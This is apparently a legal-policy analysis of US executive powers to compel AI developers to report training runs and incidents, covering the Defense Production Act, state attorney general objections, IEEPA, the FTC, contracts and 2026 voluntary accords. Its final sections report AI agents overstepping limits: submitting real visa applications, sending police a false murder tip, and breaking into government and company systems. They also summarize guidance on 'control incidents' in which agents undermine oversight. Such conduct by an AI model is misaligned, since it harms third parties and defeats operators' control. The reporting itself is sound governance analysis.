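Ball and Frazier were writing about a more ambitious idea, a review system the Trump administration was considering in May 2026 that would give the government "first access" to frontier models. Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, and Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, doubt that any law allows the president to compel this. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the act. They say the information power exists to find weak points in supply chains that matter in war and similar emergencies, so forcing a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

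They are right about access. The government's best textual argument is that its power to inspect "premises or property" covers testing, because weights are property and testing is a form of inspection. But inspecting normally means looking at what a company already has, and running thousands of prompts to discover abilities that nobody has measured is closer to an experiment.

A compulsory review before release would also delay the company's use of its own product, which section 705 does not authorise. The section similarly gives no power to order new safety tests, because it covers reports and records, and a company can report only what it knows. Executive Order 14110 was easier to defend on this point because it called for test results without requiring any tests. Ball and Frazier would avoid the problem with a voluntary system in which companies give CAISI their models two or three weeks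 before general release.

Their supply-chain reading is weaker against a one-off survey, because the 2003 sentence refers to the "capabilities" of industry, which cover more than its weak points. Questions about computing clusters, planned runs and protection against theft fit easily within a study of what American AI companies can do for national defence. Red-team results on biological weapons fit less well, because they concern what a product might do to the public more than what the industry can supply. BIS could answer that the definition includes homeland security, and that the Pentagon needs to know whether the models it buys are reliable. Still, the weaker fit and the worry about pretext make test results the part of an otherwise defensible survey that is most open to challenge.

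A standing quarterly duty may also go beyond what counts as a study. In section 705, the phrase "by regulation" and the power to require records both suit repeated filings. But a study normally has a question and an end, while the 2024 proposed rule would have required companies to report to BIS every quarter for as long as they trained large models, which looks more like supervision. BIS could correctly reply that AI changes so quickly that a survey is out of date within months. Its case would be stronger if it set a defined question for each round and an end date for the whole programme.

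The rule's catch-all demand for "other information" would have been hard to defend, because someone has to define the scope of an inquiry before it begins. The data condition would also become harder to meet with each round, as BIS built up its own records. The rule only partly addressed this, by allowing companies that had fully answered the January survey to report only what had changed.

### How a court would approach the question

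Until June 2024, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 Supreme Court case. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the court ended the practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. BIS sent out its AI survey five months before that decision and proposed its rule less than three months after it. In a lawsuit over the rule, BIS would have had to persuade the judge that the best reading of "industry studies" includes quarterly reports on red-teaming, not merely that the term could be read that way.

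Loper Bright still leaves the government room to defend its authority, because the court accepted that Congress can give officials discretion and gave the word "appropriate" as an example of language that does so. Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would therefore fix the outer limits of the power and then ask whether BIS had acted reasonably within them. Judges can also give weight to an agency's long-held, consistent interpretation. That helps BIS with ordinary surveys, but BIS has no such history of supervising one technology quarter by quarter.

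Separately, the major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress when officials claim a power of great economic or political significance, especially a new one found in an old law. The Supreme Court set out this requirement in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), a case about shifting electricity generation away from coal. Mehra thinks the AI order could trigger the doctrine. She cites the cost of preparing disclosures, the risk of delayed products, and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024, which suggest to her that Congress had yet to settle the matter.

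The major questions doctrine is a weak objection to reporting alone. BIS expected its rule to reach only a handful of large companies, at modest cost. By contrast, the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in Biden v. Nebraska (2023) to reject a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. AI may be as significant as anything the court has considered, but a requirement to report on it is much less significant. The doctrine would be a stronger objection to compulsory review before release, because the president would be claiming the power to hold back an industry's main products under the investigations section of a 1950 law.

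Mehra acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agencies. In lawsuits over Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors, appeals courts disagreed about whether it also covers presidents. That distinction would hardly matter for a BIS rule, since BIS is an agency. Mehra also expects judges to be more lenient when a president is dealing with foreign threats, but that assumption is less safe after Learning Resources v. Trump (2026). The Supreme Court held in that case that an emergency economic powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the case touched on foreign affairs.

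### The lapse of 2025 and the renewals

The act can authorise compelled reports only while it is in force. Most of the DPA expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress missed the 30 September 2025 deadline. Ramish, Prince and Amorosi explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025), a note for the law firm Haynes Boone, that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, although existing ones remained binding.

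The gap lasted about six weeks. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), a government funding law of 12 November, revived the act until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 the annual defence law extended it to 30 September 2026. The act has evidently had another short extension since then, because Phillips (2026) reported on 18 September, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that it would expire in December. That date is consistent with the stopgap funding law now in force, Public Law 119-103, which runs to 11 December. An extension is also consistent with Trump's decision in October to use the act to raise fuel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

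On 8 December 2026, the DPA appears to be in force with three days left. A proposal of that date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would move the stopgap law's deadlines to 19 March 2027. The lines changing the dates don't mention the DPA, but if its extension depends on those deadlines, it would also run to 19 March. Congress could also use the annual defence bill again. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is also dated 8 December.

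### Does section 705 outlive the rest?

The act is ambiguous about when section 705 expires. Section 717, the expiry clause, ends all of Title VII except three sections, and section 705 is not one of them. An editorial note in the U.S. Code accordingly refers readers of section 705 to section 717 for its termination. But section 705 gives the president his powers while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those words would have no effect if section 705 expired with the act, and courts try to avoid reading laws that way.

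The list of exceptions in section 717 can't be complete. It omits section 717 itself, which contains a rule protecting contracts after the act expires, and section 706, which preserves prosecutions for violations that happened before expiry. Both rules would be pointless if they expired with the act. The better reading is that section 705 survives for two years, until December 2028 if Congress lets the act lapse on 11 December.

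It would survive for narrower uses, though, such as checking whether companies had obeyed earlier orders. A new programme of AI reports would be much harder to justify, because little of the act would be left to administer. The government could rely on the sentence about industry studies, which doesn't mention the act's other powers, but a judge might still wonder why officials were starting a study under a law that Congress had allowed to expire.

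### Trump's claim that existing law is enough

Phillips reported that in September 2026 Trump rejected calls for new AI rules, claiming that the government could already deal with threats from AI under the DPA and other national security laws. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He has a point about collecting information, at least while the act remains in force, because his commerce secretary could probably already send developers another survey.

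The claim is much weaker if it means the DPA could stop a dangerous training run. None of the three titles expressly lets the president forbid one or block a model's release. The closest power is Title I's authority to allocate facilities. In theory, a president could assign data-centre capacity to government work and leave a developer without enough chips. But the president can't use Title I to control the civilian market for a material unless that material is scarce and essential to national defence, and unless the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Phillips also reported that experts had warned that nobody had tested these Cold War tools against frontier models.

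In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, news organisations reported that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the DPA to make the company supply the model on the military's terms. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The threat concerned the supply of a product, presumably under Title I, so it is weak evidence on whether section 705 covers reports on training.

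### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend the act to 30 September 2031 and rewrite much of it. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. That would give BIS a firmer basis for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the question on which its current authority looks weakest.

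The bill would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how fields such as AI affect activities essential to national defence. That would make it difficult to argue that AI lies outside the act's concerns. The bill would narrow Title I by letting the president use its priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

The bill would change section 705 only modestly. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000, though general sentencing law already allows fines of that size. It would also bar the president from using the information he collects to obtain sensitive personal data. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill contains no duty to report training runs and would leave BIS relying on the same sentence about industry studies.

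## What did state attorneys general object to?

In February 2024, 20 Republican state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, told the Biden administration that it had no authority to make AI developers report to it. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies under consumer protection law and often sues the federal government. NIST lists the states' comment under 2 February, a week after the Commerce Department sent developers its first survey.

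The attorneys general raised the reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 in reply to a request for comments that did not cover it. In December 2023, NIST (2023) asked for comments on the guidelines it had to write under the order, including those for red-teaming. Its request concerned sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, on safety guidelines, AI-generated content and international standards. In a passage reproduced in RedState's *Republican Attorneys General Rip Biden Executive Order* (2024), the attorneys general admitted that parts of their comment were "broader than the specific requests". They still had a reason to raise reporting with NIST, because companies would have to report the results of tests based on its red-teaming guidance.

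The states wrote seven months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its quarterly reporting rule, so they objected to the order, not the rule's details. It is unclear whether any of them commented on the rule that autumn.

### Production and supervision

The main legal argument, according to the Utah Attorney General's summary, was that the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same argument at a House hearing on 21 March 2024. He quoted the attorneys general's description of the order as "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything" (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024).

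That is a fair objection to using Titles I and III, but the reporting duty rested on section 705, which gives the government power to collect information. The military limit is also out of date, because Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence since 1950.

Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, cited the letter and said this use of the DPA appeared to be "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the act was for wars and emergencies, and that any AI emergency would not be temporary, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Section 705 does not require a war or a declared emergency. But Mace was right to worry about the missing end date, which became a weakness of the BIS proposal too. She overstated the duty when she said developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering" new AI systems, since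 the order's thresholds excluded nearly all such systems.

Another witness, Chilson (2024), head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called section 4.2 a misuse of the DPA but accepted that the president could require many of the information-gathering steps elsewhere in the order. He objected mainly that section 4.2 put new obligations on private companies. The distinction between directing agencies and obligating companies is more useful than the one between production and supervision, because a president can tell federal agencies to study AI without the DPA but needs a law to make a company answer questions.

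The attorneys general also accused the president of giving the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function" through mandatory testing and reporting. But section 4.2 did not let the department stop a training run or delay a release, and it did not require any company to carry out tests.

### Reports as a pretext

The attorneys general called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext", according to Shaw (2024) in *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*. They believed the government really wanted to find out who was developing AI models, supervise the work and exert pressure "to bend those AI models to the administration's liking".

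The administration had said openly that it wanted to know who was building powerful models, so that was not a hidden motive. The accusation about pressure is more serious. Section 4.2 did not let officials order changes to a model, but they could have pressured a company without that formal power. A developer that has just handed over its security plans and worst test results may be reluctant to argue with the officials who hold them, especially if it also wants government contracts.

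There is little evidence that the Biden administration had such a plan. Republicans in Congress were still looking for proof in March 2025, more than a year after the first survey. That month, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether Biden's officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Mehra's suspicion, that officials were using national defence as cover for safety regulation, has more support.

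The attorneys general had a stronger case when they complained of a "governmental black box", meaning that the government had not disclosed how it would use the information. Neither Raimondo's announcement of the survey nor the department's summary a year after the order explained this. Section 705 protects companies' answers, but it doesn't require the government to keep its own plans secret. The Commerce Department could have met much of this objection, without exposing any developer's secrets, by publishing the scope and purpose of its inquiry, which the section required officials to define anyway.

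The attorneys general also argued in the letter that a "bureaucratic and nebulous" process would discourage development and entrench the largest technology companies. This was a weak objection to the order as written, because the 10^26 threshold put the burden on those companies and spared nearly everyone else. It would become stronger if the government lowered the threshold, or if training costs fell enough for small developers to cross it.

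### The fear of censorship

The attorneys general's most political claim was that federal control over AI could lead to censorship of models' answers in the name of fighting "disinformation". They had some basis for raising the subject, since *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) listed disinformation among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, along with fraud, discrimination and bias.

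The reporting duty had very little to do with disinformation. Companies initially had to report test results on four subjects, and only one, the use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events", was at all related. That phrase could cover a propaganda campaign, but in a list with software vulnerabilities and self-replication it more naturally describes a model acting through other software. Section 4.5 dealt with labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, which does not require anyone to judge whether the content is true. The attorneys general also warned that the order would force developers to prove that their models could tackle disinformation, but neither the reporting duty nor Section 4.5 required this.

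NIST's guidance was a more plausible route to political bias. The order's definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws testers look for. NIST could have recommended tests of political content under that heading, and companies would then have had to report the results. The simplest protection would be a closed list of subjects, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. BIS later did the opposite by including a catch-all demand for "other information".

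Officials have since put political pressure on AI companies without needing training reports. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, one of the 20 states, opened an investigation into Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The New York Times' *The chat-bot culture wars are here* reported that he wanted to know whether they were training their systems to give biased answers about President Trump. Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI" the same month. Platformer's article pointed out that Bailey's complaint was logically the opposite of Jordan's, since Bailey was in effect accusing the companies of censoring their models too little on the subject of Trump.

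Bailey's investigation makes the fear of political pressure more credible. It also weakens the case against reporting in particular, because an official who dislikes a chatbot's opinions can find them by asking it questions, and would learn nothing about its politics from the number of operations used to train it.

### Who should decide

The attorneys general wanted AI policy settled "by our constitutional, democratic process, not by executive fiat". Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like* (2024) reported that they asked the administration to work with Congress and the states on bipartisan solutions. The administration could reply that Congress had already given the president the power to collect information when it passed the DPA, so the dispute depends on how far that power extends under section 705.

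Defenders of the order also wanted Congress to act. At the March hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, quoted witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, including one who had called the order and a related White House memo "a big first step" and said "Congress must now kick in". The two sides disagreed about whether the president could demand reports in the meantime.

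The order's critics disagreed about the role of the states. Fishel and Gouverneur (2025), in *AI is Now the Domain of State AGs*, read the 20-state letter as support for a decentralised, state-based approach. This goes a little further than the letter itself, which included Congress alongside the states. Thierer quoted the letter with approval in testimony where he also urged Congress to override state and local AI laws that conflicted with one another.

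Attorneys general as a group were not hostile to transparency, either. In June 2023, a bipartisan coalition of them had written to another Commerce Department agency recommending transparency standards, regular testing and outside audits for high-risk AI, according to JD Supra.

### The defence of state laws

Fifteen of the 20 states wrote to the Treasury about AI in financial services on 12 August 2024, under the letterhead of the Tennessee Attorney General (2024). They asked the department not to politicise its AI rules, create barriers to entry or try to preempt (displace) the state laws they used to protect consumers. Republican attorneys general were already resisting federal preemption while Biden was president.

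In 2025 the pressure to preempt state AI laws came from Trump's White House and Republicans in Congress. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reports that 40 attorneys general opposed a proposed ban on such laws in May. The National Association of Attorneys General wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November, on behalf of a bipartisan group of 36, after a similar proposal came up for the annual defence bill. The group argued that a ban would stop states from responding quickly to scams and to chatbots that harm children. It offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" (Insurance Journal, 2025) and did not reject federal rules altogether.

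In December, 23 attorneys general told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, that it had no authority to override state AI laws. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the signatories.

| Letter | Recipient | Signatories | Of the original 20 states | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Commerce Department | 20 | 20 | No federal supervision of AI without Congress |
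| August 2024 | Treasury | 15 | 15 | No political agenda in AI rules and no preemption |
| November 2025 | Congress | 36 | 7 | No ban on state AI laws |
| December 2025 | FCC | 23 | 2 | No preemption by the agency |

The seven states that signed both the February 2024 and November 2025 letters were Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. Only Tennessee and Utah signed all four letters in the table. The other 13 of the original 20 signed neither the November nor the December letter, though this doesn't prove they favoured preemption.

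The 2024 group therefore did not change its mind. Twenty-nine of the 36 signatories in November 2025 had not joined the earlier letter, and most of them were Democrats. Attorneys general of both parties may find it easier to spot federal overreach when the other party holds the White House. Tennessee and Utah are the best evidence of a consistent principle, because they told both the Commerce Department under Biden and the FCC under Trump that executive officials can't take powers over AI that Congress has not given them.

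Some Utah Republicans made a similar objection to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* quotes state representative Doug Fiefia calling it "an overreaching act". The argument about executive power was of little use against the defence bill, because Congress would have been imposing the ban. The 36 attorneys general argued mainly that the ban would do harm.

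Their aims had changed more than their view of executive power. In 2024 the 20 states wanted to protect developers from federal demands, while the 2025 coalitions wanted to keep the power to make their own. West Virginia, one of the original 20, helped lead a letter from 42 attorneys general to AI companies in December 2025 (Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*). The Hartford Business Journal reported that they called for comprehensive safety testing, clear warnings and procedures to recall or disable dangerous systems. Utah preferred cooperation, and Derek Brown, who succeeded Reyes, set up a task force on AI safeguards with North Carolina that worked with OpenAI and Microsoft (Deseret News, 2025).

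The National Association of Attorneys General gave six examples of what state AI laws do, such as restricting deepfakes, spam calls and algorithmic rent-setting. None concerns training runs. But a ban on all state AI laws would also have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, its frontier AI law. By late 2025, Utah and Tennessee were in effect defending California's right to require reports from AI developers, although they had earlier denied that a president could require developers to report to the federal government.

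## What can the US executive branch demand under other powers?

A president who could not rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA) would still have several ways to get information from AI companies. Emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order almost any company to answer questions about its business. Agencies can also write reporting duties into their contracts. None of these would give the government notice of every large training run, though the FTC's power probably comes closest. The Trump administration cited no law when it told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents immediately.

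### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once a president has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It lets him investigate, regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can also require "any person" to keep records and give full information about such a transaction "either before, during, or after" it happens. Under this power, banks already have to tell the Treasury within ten business days when they freeze property because of American sanctions.

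For deals with foreigners, this power is a better basis for advance notice than section 705 of the DPA. The penalties are also much heavier. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. For example, 20,000 H100 chips running at half of top speed would take 117 days to perform 10^26 operations. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, a foreign customer would pay about $112 million to rent them, and a cloud company that hid the deal could face a civil penalty of about $225 million.

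The Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA in this way on 29 January 2024, when it published a proposed rule for American cloud companies. The rule relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 and on two later executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, aimed to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The second, Executive Order 14110, added a requirement to report training runs.

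Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and details of training and security practices. Cloud companies would also have had to get the same information from foreign resellers of their services.

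The order's interim test for these foreign runs required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster fast enough to meet the order's cluster threshold. The 20,000 rented H100s would have been too slow, so the provider would not have had to report the run. The Commerce Department's proposal left the technical conditions for later, so the department could have closed this gap when it set them.

A cloud company also has limited information about its customers' training runs. It knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the largest run the customer could complete. But it may not know whether the customer is training one big model, training several small ones or running a model to answer users' questions, and it would have to ask the customer for most other details.

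The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction to collect training reports but left his own 2021 order on customer identification in place. A president could probably restore that instruction with a new order under the same emergency.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026, Learning Resources v. Trump, does little to prevent this. The court held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, partly because IEEPA's list of powers never mentions tariffs. The list does mention investigating, and the act expressly provides for reports. A judge applying the court's reasoning to the cloud proposal would therefore find the express language that was missing in the tariff case.

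The ruling would matter much more if a president used IEEPA to demand reports from every American developer. A company that trains a model in its own American data centre, with its own staff, is not obviously dealing in foreign property. The government could cite foreign ties, since several leading developers have foreign investors and nearly all have foreign customers. But most large American companies have such ties, and after Learning Resources a court would be reluctant to read a law about foreign threats as a general power to demand information from them.

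The administration has been willing to control foreigners' access to AI more directly. In June, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute at New York University, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Such a ban restricts who can use a finished model but doesn't require the developer to disclose how it trained the model.

### The Communications Act

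The Communications Act of 1934 gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wide powers to demand reports, but mainly from telephone companies and other "common carriers", which transmit customers' messages for a fee. A company that trains a language model is not a carrier. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband providers, which do carry traffic, fall outside the act's carrier rules. The FCC sometimes claims further powers to carry out its stated duties, but another appeals court rejected such a claim in Comcast v. FCC (2010) because the FCC had not tied its action to any particular duty in the act.

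Trump has nevertheless tried to give the FCC a role. WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* describes how his December 2025 order against state AI laws enlisted both the FTC and the FCC. The order directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The FCC does not appear to have adopted one. If it did, it would have to explain how a law about wires and radio covers the training of a model. In December 2025, 23 attorneys general made much the same point to the FCC.

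The act also lets a president take over or close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. In an extreme case, a president might try to use this power to cut a data centre's links to the outside world, but could not use it to make the owner file a report.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC require companies to file "annual or special" reports, under oath, on their organisation, conduct, practices and management, even if the FTC does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Morton Salt (1950) that such a demand is lawful if the subject is within the agency's authority, the questions are clear enough and the information is reasonably relevant.

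The word "annual" matters because a permanent duty was the hardest part of the 2024 proposed rule to defend under the DPA. In the 1970s the FTC made several hundred large manufacturers file yearly reports on each of their lines of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. In January 2024 the agency also used section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their AI investments and partnerships. It could ask the same companies what training runs they plan for the coming year and how they will protect the weights. Paperwork law requires White House clearance only for identical questions to ten or more recipients, and there may be fewer than ten frontier developers.

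A developer could still object that the FTC's job is consumer protection and competition. Questions about computing clusters fit a study of competition, but questions about biological weapons fit badly, and a judge might suspect that the FTC was collecting the answers for someone else. The FTC must keep trade secrets confidential. It can share protected material with law enforcement agencies that promise to do the same, but CAISI, which tests AI models for the government, is not a law enforcement agency, so the people best able to understand the answers might never see them. The FTC also has no authority over genuine non-profits, so a university that the BIS rule would have covered could escape an FTC demand.

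The FTC can issue a compulsory demand for documents or testimony when it suspects a violation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a company refuses such a demand, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it.

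An FTC investigation covers only the companies and subjects the agency chooses. Documents about an incident may describe the training run behind the model, but the FTC gets them long after the run, and a developer that starts a new run has no duty to tell the FTC.

The FTC can also enforce some voluntary promises. If a company tells the public that it protects its model weights in a certain way and does not, the agency can sue it for deceiving consumers, provided the claim mattered to them.

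### Conditions in government contracts

A government that buys AI can ask for information in the contract. Defence contractors must already report within 72 hours any cyber incident affecting systems that hold sensitive military information. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" directed agencies to include political neutrality terms in contracts for language models. Sellers could meet those terms partly by disclosing their instructions to the model, the model's specifications and its test results. The order also directed agencies to avoid asking for the weights where practicable.

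An agency could use similar terms to require notice of a training run. The most natural clause would cover a model the agency plans to use, because a buyer has an interest in knowing who can tamper with the model and what its tests found. A seller that broke the clause could lose the contract, and one that knowingly lied to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

A contract clause covering every model the seller trains, including those it will never sell to the government, would be harder to defend. The 1949 law on federal purchasing lets a president set policies for economical and efficient buying. Appeals courts blocked President Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' employees partly because they thought it was too loosely related to that aim. The government would need to show that a developer's other training runs affect the product the government is buying, perhaps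 because a thief who broke into one project could reach the rest.

Contract conditions also bind only companies that agree to sell to the government on its terms. A leading developer may refuse terms it dislikes even when a large customer threatens it, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026.

### Voluntary review and the September accord

The second Trump administration began with arrangements that required none of these powers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to The Next Web, it created a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and a voluntary system in which companies submit frontier models for review 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

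The earlier 90-day testing was probably not mandatory, although The Next Web described it that way. A draft that leaked in May, quoted by Gizmodo, expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The signed order kept the review voluntary, and could hardly have made it mandatory without a statute.

The review is also tied to release. Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before announcing it, so a 30-day review would have begun after employees had used the model for 12 days. If a company kept a model only for internal use, the review would never start.

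On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: developers should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

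Those reports go to the company's own directors. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no requirement that a company tell the government about a training run, a test result or an incident. By contrast, the companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments in 2023 agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, were not among the six companies in the accord.

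Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The FTC might try to treat a company's signature as a public promise, but that case would be hard to make because the accord describes what companies "should" do and few customers are likely to have relied on it.

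### The October directive

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force issued its first demand five days later.

Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Another Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

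The task force's leaders responded with a statement to the whole industry, saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

They cited no statute, regulation or executive order that created the obligation, only the government's responsibility to protect its systems and a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the September accord. But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and a president cannot give a task force powers over private companies that he does not have himself. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

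The administration might have found a legal basis for part of the demand by sending a survey under the DPA, broadening the FTC's questions or writing a reporting clause into each developer's contracts. Each option would have taken some preparation and left out some companies or incidents. Investigators can also subpoena records if they suspect a crime, but a subpoena is for investigating an incident they already know about.

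Seven weeks after the directive, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, concluded that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment. It added that the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a model acted without instructions. Some state laws require incident reports, but the task force did not rely on them.

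No company appears to have publicly refused the demand or challenged it in court. That is weak evidence that the demand is lawful, because any developer might reasonably cooperate with officials who buy its products, test its models and can investigate it. Anthropic had already told the government about the visa applications before the task force issued its statement, and it published its own report the same day. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the companies.

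If a company refused a demand that had no legal basis, officials would have to find a law to rely on before they could fine it or get a court order for the report. The confidentiality rules in section 705 of the DPA would not protect a report requested outside the DPA, although trade secret laws might. The next president could drop the demand without revoking anything. A company that did report would still have to tell the truth, because lying to a federal agency is a crime even when the answer is voluntary.

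The directive responded to a real problem with slow disclosure. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

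Officials would not learn about training runs from faster incident reports. In its report on the visa applications, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had misbehaved, but it did not have to include how many operations it used to train the model, where the cluster was or who could copy the weights. Getting those details requires a different rule, perhaps one closer to the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan that DiMolfetta described.

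### Building the reporting system

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, got the job of building the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. According to the White House, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The task force had thus declared reporting compulsory before it had a system for receiving the reports, and without planning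 a regulation to support the requirement.

The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer describes the guidance in detail and makes clear that it is voluntary. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that undermine the limits or oversight its operator has set. An incident can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. The guidance excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause, so a jailbreak would normally belong in Michael's system but would not count as a control incident.

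The agencies also want reports of near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They ask companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These requests are more useful than the directive, which never defined an incident. They also cover some events during training, so they may occasionally give officials information about a model long before its release.

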